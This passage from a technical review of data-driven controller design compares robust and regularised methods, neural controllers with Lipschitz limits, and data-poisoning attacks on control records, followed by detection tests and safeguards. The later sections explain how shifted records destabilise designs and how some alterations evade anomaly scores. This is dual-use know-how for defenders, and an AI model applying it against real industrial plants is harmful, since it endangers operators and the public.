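|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor position | 1.05 | 1.42 | – | – |
| Suspension | 1.01 | 1.24 | 5.62 | – |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.38 | – |
| Aircraft pitch | 1.20 | 3.21 | – | – |
| Ball and beam | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| Three tanks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | – |

At ε = 10⁻² no system had a solution. The robust design is cautious partly because it multiplies ε by the largest entry of the whole record, while the worst-case search changed each matrix only in proportion to that matrix's own largest entry.

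The certainty-equivalence penalty works over a wider range of changes. At the sizes of change where it kept at least 70% of the loops stable, the robust program found no controller for the motor, the pendulum or the tanks, and for the other three systems its guarantee raised the control cost to 2.9 to 5.6 times the optimum. A designer who can keep errors below about one part in 100,000 can get a guarantee with little added control cost on four of the six systems. When errors reach one part in 1,000, usually only the penalty gives a controller.

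### Describing the errors more tightly

Describing the entrywise limits more precisely can avoid much of the caution. Kaminaga and Sasahara treat the set of possible errors as a sum of many small sets, one per entry, and enclose the sum in a single ellipsoid-shaped set. The sum can also represent the related errors that one faulty reading puts in several places in the record.

Many enclosures are possible, and the one with the smallest volume isn't necessarily the best for control. Kaminaga and Sasahara therefore choose the enclosure and the controller together. Choosing both at once normally creates products of unknowns, which make the problem hard to solve, but a rescaling removes them. In a test on a system with a = 1.2, b = 0.6, 20 samples and ε = 0.15, the joint method found a stabilising gain, while designing for a precomputed small-volume enclosure failed. On the aircraft model, the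 joint method found a solution for a much larger share of records, more than 75% higher for ε between about 0.0016 and 0.0025.

The drawback is computing time, because the number of small sets grows with the length of the record. Kaminaga and Sasahara (2026), in *Convex Reformulation of Minkowski-Sum Outer Approximation for Matrix Ellipsoids in Data-Driven Control*, found a fast way to compute the smallest enclosure first. On a pendulum model with 5 to 13 samples and ε = 0.0002, their method was at least 100 times faster than the joint method, but its performance guarantee was weaker at every record length.

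Another option is to keep the limits as polytopes (sets with flat sides), as *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) does. But with measurement noise, the mismatch in the data depends on the unknown A, so the designer has to enlarge the set by a certified bound on A's effect.

### Is a penalty a softer version of the same constraint?

For one state and errors in the next states only, the robust condition reduces to

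|â + b̂K| + r·q < 1, with q² = [K 1](ΓΓᵀ)⁻¹[K 1]ᵀ

where r² is the total squared error allowed minus the sum of squared residuals. The number q is the size of the smallest weights G that represent K. Once the free part of G is gone, the size penalty charges exactly ηPq². The robust design limits this quantity and the penalty puts a price on it. In a convex problem, a limit and a price lead to the same solution if the price is right, so the size penalty is in this sense a softened robust constraint. The match is only approximate with several states, where the robust condition depends on the direction of the errors as well as on their total size. The certainty-equivalence penalty doesn't fit this reading, because it charges only the free part.

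The robust constraint determines the penalty weight from the error bound and the recorded data, whereas with a hand-tuned penalty the designer has to guess the weight η. This addresses Esmzad and Modares's objections to hand tuning.

A penalised design also returns a gain even when the evidence for it is weak. In the badly conditioned record with inputs 1 and 2.1, one next state is wrong by 0.1, and the certainty-equivalence and size penalties both returned destabilising gains. If the designer assumes an error bound of 0.1, no gain passes the robust test.

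### When the assumed bound is wrong

The guarantee depends on δ or ε being a valid bound. *Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems with State-Dependent Representation* suggests taking the bound from sensor specifications, earlier experiments or known limits on disturbances. For Gaussian noise, any finite bound holds only with probability below one.

If the bound is too large, the designer will notice that the design performs poorly or has no solution. A bound that is too small may go unnoticed. Suppose the 100 next states are wrong by 0.3 in the worst pattern but the designer assumes 0.1. The disc around (1.2, 0.7) excludes the true system, so the gain −2.3 passes the test even though the true loop is −1.1, which is unstable. There are no residuals to reveal the error.

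An even smaller bound can make the test meaningless. In the record of three transitions, one next state is wrong by 0.01. If the designer assumes that no next state is off by more than 0.003, no linear system is consistent with the record. N is then negative definite, and a large enough α satisfies the condition for every gain, including K = 0, which leaves the loop unstable at 1.2. Kaminaga and Sasahara exclude this case by assuming that the bound is true, which guarantees at least one consistent system. The designer should first check that the least-squares residuals fit within the bound.

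A longer record can also shrink the set of consistent systems, but only if the noise is close to its allowed limit. On the aircraft model, Kaminaga and Sasahara found that the guaranteed performance approached the optimum as the record grew from 10 to 1,000 samples. They drew the errors at random from the whole allowed set, and in long records such draws lie close to its edge. The residuals are then almost as large as the limit allows, so the set of consistent systems is small. With the worst error pattern, the residuals are zero and the disc's radius stays at ε however long the record is.

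## Neural and other nonlinear controllers

A linear controller is a matrix with a few entries, so data errors can only change those entries. A neural controller computes the input as u = π(x), where the function π may have thousands of adjustable weights and its output can change sharply between nearby states. Engineers usually train neural controllers to imitate an expert (a person, or a slower and more elaborate controller) from recorded pairs of states and inputs. Others first fit a model, then train the controller until it meets a stability condition on that model.

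### Sensitivity to the state and sensitivity to the data

The Lipschitz constant L of a controller is the smallest number for which ‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ at all states x and y. It limits how much the input changes when the measured state changes, and for a linear controller it equals ‖K‖. Data sensitivity is instead how much π itself changes when the training data change.

A designer learns a gain K for the scalar system with a = 1.2 and b = 1 by applying least squares to recorded expert inputs. One record has 10,000 demonstrations from state 1 by an expert with a gain of −2. Another has a single demonstration from state 0.01 by an expert with a gain of −0.3. Both gains stabilise the system.

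| Demonstrations | Gain | Change in input from a sensor error of 0.01 | Change in gain from an error of 0.01 in one recorded input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from state 1 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.000001 |
| 1 from state 0.01 | −0.3 | 0.003 | 1 |

The steep controller hardly depends on any single entry in its record. The gentle controller has a low Lipschitz constant, but an upward error of 0.01 in its record changes its gain to +0.7 and the closed-loop coefficient to 1.9.

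Limiting the controller's Lipschitz constant L guarantees stability if the system is already stable without control and the limit is small enough. For the system x⁺ = ax + bu with a = 0.5 and b = 1, every controller with π(0) = 0 and L below 0.5 keeps the loop stable, whatever errors the training data contain, because the next state is at most (0.5 + L) times the present one in magnitude. Limiting L gives no such guarantee when a = 1.2. Stabilising this system takes a negative gain greater than 0.2 in magnitude, so a limit of 0.2 or less rules out every stabilising controller. A limit of 1 allows gains from −1 to 1, but only those between −1 and −0.2 stabilise the system.

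A designer who trusts some stabilising gain can avoid this problem by learning only a correction to it. With K = −1.2, the closed loop consists of the correction alone, so it is stable for any correction with a Lipschitz constant below 1, whatever the data were.

### How far one sample can move a learned function

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a learning algorithm as uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one training sample changes the loss at any point by at most β. Replacing a sample means removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β. Uniform stability is a different property from closed-loop stability.

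Their main examples are kernel methods, which build the learned function g from bumps centred on the recorded states. Applied to a controller, the method chooses g to minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(xᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ‖g‖²

where N is the number of samples and ‖g‖ is a norm that grows with the size and roughness of g. The proof that one sample matters little takes three steps:

1. At the old solution, the gradient of the old objective is zero. The new objective differs in one sample, which has weight 1/N, so its gradient there is at most 2s/N, where s is the largest gradient that one sample's error can have.
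2. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex: its gradient grows by at least 2λ for each unit of distance from its minimum.
3. The new solution therefore lies within 2s/N divided by 2λ, or s/(λN), of the old one.

With the usual Gaussian bumps, g's output at any state changes by no more than the change in g measured in this norm. If the recorded inputs and the predictions all lie between −1 and 1, s is at most 4. With λ = 0.1 and N = 1,000, replacing one sample then changes the controller's output by at most 0.04 at any state.

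The bound has the right order of magnitude for a sample far from all the others. The learned output there is u/(1 + λN), or u/101, so changing a recorded input from 1 to −1 moves it by about 0.02. But the learner then returns only 0.01 where the expert chose 1. If the system needs the expert's input to stay stable in a rarely visited state, the penalty has removed almost all of it. In the linear case, the ridge penalty similarly suppresses control in weakly excited directions.

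The decay with N depends on how the designer scales the weight. The ridge weight α in earlier sections multiplies the squared size of the model in an objective that sums the squared errors, whereas λ belongs to an objective that averages them, so α = λN. If α stays fixed while the record grows, the bound s/(λN) equals s/α and does not shrink, although the data still reduce the influence of each sample in well-excited directions. If λ stays fixed, the bound shrinks as 1/N, but the regularisation leaves a bias that more data cannot remove.

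The result is also of little use when every sample contains an error. If every recorded input is off by up to ε, then by the same three steps the output can change by up to ε/λ for any N, or 10ε when λ = 0.1. A longer record therefore gives no more protection here than for linear designs.

*Stability and Generalization* uses β to bound the gap between the training error and the error on new data. For regularised methods the bound is of order 1/(λ√N), so it is informative only if λ is well above 1/√N.

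### One replaced sample in a closed loop

In a feedback loop, a slightly different controller produces slightly different states, to which it then reacts. Fabiani follows this process in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* by comparing two loops that start from the same state, with controllers trained on records that differ in one sample. At each step, the difference between their inputs splits into two parts:

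- ν, the difference because the same controller sees two different states
- w, the difference because two different controllers see the same state

The state sensitivity of the controller limits ν, and its data sensitivity limits w. The gap between the two states, Δx, follows

Δx⁺ = AΔx + B(ν + w)

so w acts like an outside disturbance that enters the loop at every step.

For one state with b = 1, let c be the closed-loop coefficient under the fixed linear part of the controller, and L the Lipschitz constant of the learned correction. At each step, the gap between the two states is at most |c| + L times its previous value, plus |w|. If |c| + L is below 1, the gap never exceeds |w|/(1 − |c| − L). With c = 0, L = 0.5 and the change of |w| = 0.04 from the numerical instance above, this limit is 0.08. With L = 0.9 it is 0.4, and with L above 1 the bound no longer applies.

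Fabiani's general condition replaces |Δx| by V = ΔxᵀPΔx, with P ⪰ I, and requires

V(Δx⁺) ≤ τ²V(Δx) + s‖w‖²

for every ν that the known limits on the controller allow. Here s is a number that measures how strongly the disturbance enters. If this holds with τ below 1, and replacing a sample changes the controller's output by at most ζ, the gap is at most ζ·√(s/(1 − τ²)). For a fixed τ, finding the smallest s is a semidefinite program, so a designer only has to search over one number. The square root depends on the loop and ζ on the learning method, and ζ falls as 1/N for the kernel method above with a fixed λ.

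The 1/N decay described earlier comes from Fabiani's experiment with a two-state system and a stabilising linear gain. An expert adds a smooth correction of at most 0.6 in magnitude. Kernel ridge regression with λ = 0.001 learns this correction from N states drawn at random from a square. For each N, Fabiani replaced a sample in 30 different ways and recorded both the largest change in the correction anywhere on the square and the largest final gap between the two states.

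The theory predicts this rate but not the size of the effect. For Gaussian bumps and N = 1,000, the proven bound allows one sample to change the correction by up to 39, although the expert's correction never exceeds 0.6. This bound is larger than s/(λN) because Fabiani does not assume that the predictions stay in the range of the data, which matters when λ is small. Bousquet and Elisseeff's requirement is also conservative, since a λ of 0.001 would need far more than a million samples.

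The experiment also does not test the condition on the loop. Close to the origin, where the expert's correction has its full slope, the linearised closed loop has a spectral radius of exactly 1, so no τ below 1 can satisfy the condition. The replacement samples were correct records of the expert's behaviour, drawn from the same distribution as the originals. The measured sensitivity therefore shows how much the controller depends on which states happened to be recorded, and a false sample could change the controller more.

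### Learning from an expert under a Lipschitz limit

Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, fit a controller to an expert's recorded inputs while constraining its Lipschitz constant to at most L. They assume that the expert is optimal for its task and that neither the system nor the task is known to the learner. They study errors in the finished controller's observations and use noise-free demonstrations.

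Let d be the largest sensor error and e the largest difference between the learned input and the expert's at any state within a distance r of the target. The learned loop then stays within that region if

ℓ(Ld + e) ≤ (1 − q)r

where ℓ is the most the next state can change per unit of input, and q < 1 is the largest fraction of a deviation that remains after one step under the expert. From the edge of the region, the expert would bring the state to within qr of the target. The sensor error changes the input by at most Ld and the learning error adds at most e, so together they push the state out again by at most ℓ(Ld + e). The state settles in a neighbourhood of the target and need not reach it, because e need not vanish there.

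In the scalar system with an expert gain of −0.7, ℓ is 1 and q is 0.5. For r = 1, the condition allows Ld + e up to 0.5. A controller with L = 1 and a sensor error of 0.2 may therefore differ from the expert by up to 0.3.

A tighter limit makes the term Ld smaller, but it increases e once L falls below the expert's own Lipschitz constant. Al Makdah and colleagues show this on a path-following vehicle with four states and two inputs, using an LQR controller with a gain of norm 0.51 as the expert. The learner reproduced the expert exactly with L = 1 but could not with L = 0.1, where it tracked the path worse than the expert when the sensors were perfect. With sensor errors of up to 0.5, the controller with L = 1 got worse, while the one with L = 0.1 performed almost as before. These errors could change the input by up to 0.26 in the first controller and 0.05 in the second. They conclude that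 there may be a trade-off between performance with perfect sensors and robustness to sensor errors.

The limit also helps with the data, because it restricts what the controller can do between demonstrations. If every state in the region lies within a distance δ of a demonstration, the learned input differs from the expert's by at most

e ≤ (L + L*)δ + t

where L* is the expert's Lipschitz constant and t the largest error on the training data. Al Makdah and colleagues prove how likely a given δ is for N random demonstrations. Errors of up to ε in the recorded inputs, which they do not consider, would add ε to the right side, once and without amplification. With L = 1, L* = 0.51, δ = 0.1, a perfect fit and ε = 0.05, the learned input is off by at most 0.2. By contrast, the badly conditioned record from the linear analysis multiplied a small error by 22 on its way to the gain. The price is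 that demonstrations must cover the whole region densely, while a linear fit needs only n + m samples.

Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, turn this kind of bound into a rule for collecting data. They train a network to imitate model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, and use the network's Lipschitz properties to choose samples that keep the imitation error below a set limit. Adding the sensitivities of the optimisation problem to the training reduced both the number of samples needed and the network's Lipschitz constant, and on a simulated pendulum the network matched the original controller more closely.

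Without dense coverage, a Lipschitz limit does not stop errors from accumulating. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds for learners that return smooth, Lipschitz controllers, and these hold even for systems that are stable without control. If the system may be unstable without control, errors can compound exponentially whatever kind of controller the learner returns. These results are consistent with the guarantee of Al Makdah and colleagues, which assumes a small error at every state in the region. An expert's demonstrations mostly cover the states that the expert visits, so a learner that strays from them has no data showing how to return.

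Many people use Lipschitz limits for other purposes. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots added them to reinforcement learning mainly to suppress oscillating movements. Turan and Jäschke (2024), in *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems*, reduce the controller's reaction to small sensor errors without an explicit limit, by simulating the plant (a distillation column with 50 states) together with the controller and adding measurement noise during training. They also penalise the size of the network's weights, but only as a heuristic for choosing which measurements the controller should use.

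Other designers make stability a constraint in training. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) trains the controller subject to a matrix inequality that certifies closed-loop stability. The algorithm alternates between improving the imitation and updating the certificate, and gradually removes the mismatch between the two. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) also certifies stability with a matrix inequality, and uses a projection to keep the controller within the certified set whenever the learner gathers new demonstrations. Experiments on a vehicle confirmed that the parts work together. If the model behind such a certificate is right, errors in the demonstrations can make the imitation worse but cannot make the loop unstable.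 If the model was fitted to corrupted data, the certificate's reliability depends on how accurate the model still is.

### Neural controllers for bounded data errors

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) addresses errors in the model's data directly. It considers continuous-time systems of the form ẋ = AZ(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. The designer knows the functions in Z, such as sines and products of states, but not the matrix A. Least squares estimates A as X₁Z₀†, where X₁ contains the recorded rates and Z₀ the recorded values of Z. The recorded rates contain an unknown error D, and the designer knows a matrix Δ with DDᵀ ⪯ ΔΔᵀ.

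They train two networks together. One is the controller φ(x), and the other is a Lyapunov function V(x), a positive quantity that must decrease along every path of the closed loop, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction. Both must be zero at the target, which they enforce by subtracting each network's output there. The loop is stable for every error within the bound if, for some number α > 0 and at every state x ≠ 0 in the region,

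2∇V·X₁Z₀†Z + α‖∇V·Δ‖² + (1/α)‖Z₀†Z‖² < 0

Here ∇V is the row of partial derivatives of V, and Z stands for Z(x, φ(x)). This α is unrelated to the ridge weight. The first term is twice the rate at which V changes on the fitted model. The other two terms bound the worst-case effect of the data error, which enters the rate as the product of ∇V·D and Z₀†Z.

The vector Z₀†Z contains the smallest weights with which the recorded samples reproduce the current state and input, so it plays the same part as G in direct linear design. For a linear system with one state and V = x², the best α turns the condition into

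â + b̂K + Δq < 0

where q is again the size of the smallest weights that represent K. This is the continuous-time form of the robust linear condition |â + b̂K| + rq < 1. It is slightly more cautious, because r shrinks when the fit leaves residuals and Δ does not.

Hu and colleagues point out that a solution exists only if some controller makes V decrease fast enough on the fitted model to outweigh both error terms, so the fitted system must be sufficiently controllable. Data that leave Z₀ nearly rank-deficient make the weights large and can make the condition impossible to meet, as in the linear case.

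Training can enforce the condition only at sampled states. Hu and colleagues therefore search for states that violate it, add them to the training set and repeat. A solver then checks the whole region by dividing it into small boxes and bounding the left side of the condition on each. Near the target, where every term goes to zero, they switch to a linearised analysis, which needs a bound on the curvature of the closed loop. They estimate this bound as the largest value at densely sampled points, so this step is not a strict proof.

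A test of the method on a simulated inverted pendulum used 50 samples, with an error of up to 0.01 in each recorded rate. The solver certified the condition for angles up to 180 degrees from upright and speeds up to 2 radians per second, except in a small ball that the local analysis covered. Convergence is guaranteed for starting points in a smaller set inside that region.

The bound Δ comes from the same conversion as in the linear robust design, so it grows with the square root of the number of samples T, from 0.1 at 50 samples to 0.45 at 1,000. Hu and colleagues report that a larger T makes the condition harder to satisfy, although they could still certify the controller at T = 1,000. Some of this difficulty may come from the training, because in principle the weights Z₀†Z shrink by about the same factor as Δ grows if the samples are equally varied, and a smaller α can balance the two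 terms. Either way, more samples do not increase the tolerance for errors.

The setting is limited to cases where only the recorded rates contain errors, the function library is correct, and the bound holds. The three examples have two or three states and networks with one hidden layer of 50 or 80 neurons, and the paper leaves the computing cost for larger systems to future work.

### What carries over from the linear case

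The linear results extend to nonlinear systems whose unknown parameters enter linearly, as in Hu and colleagues' model, because least squares still applies and still depends on the smallest singular value. They also hold near an equilibrium, where the controller's slope replaces K. The sensitivity of kernel controllers to data still has a provable limit because their training problem is convex.

Neural networks lack that limit. Their training problem is not convex, so the second of the three steps above fails, and a penalty on the weights does not restore it in general. Fabiani's list of methods with a proven 1/N sensitivity includes averages, regularised convex fits and kernel regression, but no neural networks. Two training runs on identical data can also produce different controllers if they start from different random weights, which does not happen with least squares.

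The closest theory is about the training algorithm. Fabiani applied the closed-loop condition to gradient descent and two variants with momentum, which reuse part of the previous step to converge faster. On strongly convex problems, the certified sensitivity to one sample rose quickly with the momentum, and settings that converged faster could be much more sensitive. Experiments would have to show whether the same holds when training neural controllers.

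Testing a neural controller is also harder. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) showed in simulation that a controller maliciously altered after training can behave normally in ordinary operation. The responses at n independent states are enough to determine a linear gain K. With a neural controller, correct responses at the tested states guarantee nothing about the states between them unless the installed controller has a Lipschitz limit. Given such a limit, the bound (L + L*)δ applies to tests as well as to demonstrations. For four states that each range from −2 to 2, a grid of about 2.5 million test states reduces δ to 0.1. With L = 1 and L* = 0.51, the input could still deviate from the expert's by 0.15 at an untested state.

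## Data changes that regularisation cannot absorb

The certainty-equivalence penalty discourages a design from exploiting residuals, the part of the data that no linear model fits. If someone alters a record so that it fits a different linear system just as well, the penalty has nothing new to penalise and steers the design towards the wrong system. The size penalty still pulls the gain towards the recorded gain, and the ridge penalty still pulls the model towards zero, but both do so whether or not the record is true.

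### A record of the wrong system

*Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, by Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, describes data altered so that a system with matrices A and B appears to have matrices A + δI and B, where δ is a number. If δ is at least 2 in magnitude, every gain that stabilises the apparent system destabilises the real one.

Suppose a = 0.5 and b = 1, but the data give a = 2.5. A gain K stabilises the estimated system if 2.5 + K lies between −1 and 1. The true closed loop, 0.5 + K, then lies between −3 and −1, so every such gain destabilises the true system. With both weights at 1, LQR picks K = −2.16. In the estimated system, about a third of any deviation remains after each step. In the true system, the deviation changes sign and grows by 66% per step, whereas without control it would halve.

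With more states, the true closed loop is the apparent one minus δI, so every eigenvalue shifts by δ. If the apparent loop is stable, its eigenvalues all lie inside the unit circle. A shift of 2 or more therefore puts every true eigenvalue outside the unit circle, and the state does not decay in any direction.

If the shift is smaller than 2, the old and new circles overlap, and Digge and colleagues prove that some gain stabilises both systems. With δ = 1.5 in the example, any gain between −1.5 and −1 does so. But the designer has no reason to choose one of these, and LQR returns −1.62, which does not stabilise the new system. In this example, LQR fails once the shift passes about 1.4. Once the shift reaches 2, no gain stabilises both systems, whichever design method is used.

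Better regularisation cannot solve this, because an unaltered record of a system with a = 2.5 could contain the same numbers as the altered record of the system with a = 0.5, and no gain stabilises both systems. A design method that uses only the record returns the same gain in both cases, so it must fail in at least one. A very strong ridge penalty would happen to work for the system with a = 0.5, because it shrinks the gain almost to zero and that system is stable without control, but the same penalty would leave the system with a = 2.5 unstable. Robust design has the same limit, since no gain passes its test if its error bound is wide enough to include both systems.

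The result holds for any design method, but it requires that someone can read the record and rewrite every recorded state. The proof also assumes a controllable linear system, sensors that measure the full state, sufficiently varied inputs and no noise. Digge and colleagues tested the result with 15 samples from the chemical reactor model that De Persis and Tesi had used. The design program reported a stabilising gain, but all the true closed-loop eigenvalues lay outside the unit circle. The same happened when they added measurement noise of up to 0.05.

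### How this differs from small worst-case changes

With no input, the recorded next state after state 1 has to change from 0.5 to 2.5, an error twice the size of the state, while the worst-case search on the three-tank system needed errors of at most half a percent of the data's range. Digge and colleagues acknowledge that their shift is large because it moves every eigenvalue equally. They suggest that shifts in selected directions might require smaller changes to the data, but leave this to future work.

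A change this large is often easy to see. If the real system is stable without control, its eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, and a shift of at least 2 puts them all above 1. The altered record then describes an unstable system. In the reactor simulation, the altered states grew exponentially and differed clearly from the true ones after a few steps. The paper calls such data hard to detect because they form a valid trajectory of some linear system. They would pass a check of internal consistency, but an engineer who knows that the plant settles without control would reject them immediately. If the plant is unstable without control, the altered record may not look so strange.

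Whether a penalty can absorb a change in the data does not depend only on the size of the change. In the record of 100 transitions, a weak actuator produced data that fitted b = 1 − ε exactly, and no value of γ changes the design from that record, even when ε is small. The loop's own stability margin protects it against a small consistent error. For example, if the data fit a = 0.6 instead of 0.5, the LQR design moves the true closed-loop pole from 0.23 to 0.17, which does little harm.

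### When part of the record is trustworthy

Shinohara and colleagues asked what a designer can still do if some of the data are protected. They assume that each sensor's readings sit in a separate store, that the designer knows which stores are protected, and that the recorded inputs are protected too.

Their proof that the designer cannot detect tampering from the dataset relies on the designer not knowing which mixture of the states each sensor measures. A clean record from one plant can therefore exactly match an altered record from another plant whose unprotected sensor measures a different mixture. Adding sensors doesn't resolve this ambiguity, and neither does knowing the largest number of stores that someone could have altered. Redundant sensors would help if the designer had a model of them, because the designer could then compare their readings to find errors.

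The unprotected part of the record adds nothing to worst-case guarantees because, if it could have been altered in any way, the systems that fit the whole record are the same as those that fit the protected part alone. This matters most for hard limits. If a plant has a maximum speed and its speed readings are unprotected, there is always a system that fits the data and breaks the limit. Shinohara and colleagues conclude that every output with a hard safety limit should be kept in protected storage.

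Their remedy is a predictive controller that works in two phases:

1. It starts with the protected data only and adds a small random signal to its inputs.
2. Once the fresh inputs have varied enough, it learns how the unprotected readings depend on recent inputs and protected readings. It uses this relation to reconstruct what the old unprotected record should have contained, and then continues with the repaired record.

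The difference between the stored and the reconstructed values also shows what someone changed. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the fresh measurements add information from outside the dataset.

In a simulation of a pendulum on a cart, the data were 120 recorded samples in which the position and angle readings were protected and the speed readings were altered. An ordinary regularised predictive controller, which used the whole record, diverged in all 20 trials. A controller that used only the protected data followed its target well but broke the speed limit, which it could not take into account. The two-phase controller broke that limit slightly at the start and then stayed within every limit.

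The regularised controller was tested with only one pair of weights and against one alteration, so the 20 failures don't show how other weights would have performed. The remedy has not been tested with noise, which the theory excludes. The random signal was at most 0.0001, while the inputs could range from −5 to 5, so ordinary sensor noise would probably mask the response to the signal. The remedy also needs new, unaltered measurements and protected sensors whose readings determine the full state.

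### What statistical tests can find

*Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) is an early study of which tests reveal altered data before a designer uses them. The designer usually knows how the experiment generated the inputs and can check that the recorded ones have the right distribution. But inputs that pass this check may still be unrelated to the states, in which case the fitted B shrinks towards zero. Russo therefore compares how well a model fits with and without the inputs. For a system with a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the test statistic from 1,000 samples was 233 with the true inputs and 0.15 with unrelated ones.

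A designer can run two more tests on the residuals. The first checks their size. Changes that do not depend on the noise increase the expected size of the residuals, so a designer who knows the noise level can notice the excess. The second checks for correlation between neighbouring residuals, which arises because an error in one recorded state enters two successive residuals. In simulations on a four-state system with 200 samples, the size test easily caught even small changes that were computed to make the residuals large.

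However, Russo also found changes that shifted the fitted model considerably while all these statistics looked normal. Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues proved in *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) that some alterations leave a given anomaly score unchanged whatever the data. Residual tests can't detect a record that describes A + δI either, because the altered data fit the wrong system as closely as the clean data fit the right one. Russo recommends combining tests based on prior knowledge of the system with statistical tests, because the prior knowledge may be biased.

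Residuals are more informative when most of the record is sound. *Defense Filters for Robust Learning of Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers records in which each time instant has less than a 50% chance of corruption, and gives finite-sample error bounds. In its experiments, relative residuals separated normal from corrupted instants, and applying ordinary least squares to the filtered data confirmed this. If someone has shifted the whole record, there is no sound majority to compare with.

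### Safeguards beside the penalty

A designer who cannot tell from the recorded data whether they are accurate has to rely on something outside the data. The possible safeguards miss different things, and some have been tested more thoroughly than others.

| Safeguard | What it addresses | What it misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and access control | Changes after signing | Faulty sensors and actuators | Official advice |
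| Keeping the record secret | Changes computed in advance | Faults and insiders | Simulations |
| Protecting the input channel | Changes that depend on the inputs | Constant sensor offsets | Proposal |
| Comparison with physical knowledge | Implausible models | Plausible but wrong models | Recommendation |
| Fresh, trusted measurements | Large errors in the model | Small errors hidden by noise | Noise-free simulation |
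| Supervised trial | Fast instability | Slow growth and hidden triggers | Official advice |

**Integrity and confidentiality.** The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other security agencies, advises organisations to store a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if any number in the file changes) with each dataset. It also recommends digital signatures for the original and every revision, a log that nobody can edit, encryption and access control. These measures guard against the rewriting that the shift by δ requires. They do not help with the weak actuator, because its faulty record would still receive a valid signature. Keeping the data secret mainly hinders outsiders, since anyone who can rewrite the record can usually read it too.

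In *Analysis and Mitigation of Data injection Attacks against Data-Driven Control*, Anand (2025) considers an attacker who alters sensor data on the network while the designer is still collecting them. In that setting, the attacker must know the inputs to mislead the designer into choosing a destabilising gain. Anand therefore suggests protecting the input channel, for example with encryption or watermarking (a hidden signal whose absence reveals tampering), but does not test these measures.

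An attacker can add a constant offset to the sensor readings without knowing the inputs, and a badly calibrated sensor can cause one without any attacker. In one of Anand's simulations, an offset of 100 raised the cost no more than an offset of 10. The design had no penalty, so it could use the offset as an extra input, and a larger offset only required smaller weights. A penalty helps, but only partly. If the states in the scalar system with a = 0.5 have variance 1, an offset of 10 moves the least-squares estimate of a to 0.995, and the LQR cost of the resulting gain is 23% higher than that of the best gain.

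Anand proposes applying a single pulse before learning starts and checking whether the readings return to zero. If there is an offset, they settle at another value. This check works only if the plant is stable without control. Adding an unknown constant to the fitted model would remove the effect of a fixed offset if the recorded data are varied enough.

**Physical knowledge.** Digge and colleagues point out that fitting a model gives engineers a natural place to validate the data, and that direct design skips this step. A designer can still fit a model with little extra effort and compare it with what is known about the plant. For example, the levels of tanks with no inflow cannot rise, so a model in which they more than double at every step must be wrong. This check would not catch a modest error in the strength of an actuator.

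Repeating the experiment can expose altered data. In the scalar example, one trustworthy transition from state 1 with no input ends near 0.5, while the altered record predicts 2.5. Smaller discrepancies take more repetitions to detect. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, it takes about 36 repetitions for a discrepancy of 0.05 to stand out by three standard errors. The repeat must use other sensors, another actuator or at least another storage path, or it may reproduce the same fault. *Secure Data Reconstruction* (Yan, Markovsky and Lygeros, 2025) similarly uses an earlier record to check whether later data are malicious, which only works if the earlier record is clean.

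Before relying on a new gain, operators can run a supervised trial from a small deviation, with a trusted controller ready to take over. In the scalar example, a deviation of 0.1 should shrink to 0.004 in three steps according to the record, but it grows to 0.46. Slow instability is harder to spot. With the altered three-tank design, a deviation would grow by only 17% in a ten-second trial. A trial also won't expose a controller that misbehaves only when a particular signal appears, like those Burbano and colleagues studied.

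CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) calls on operators of critical infrastructure to use thorough testing, human oversight and failsafe mechanisms. It also warns that a central store of operational data can help an attacker plan more targeted damage, which is a reason to restrict access to the training record even after the controller is running.
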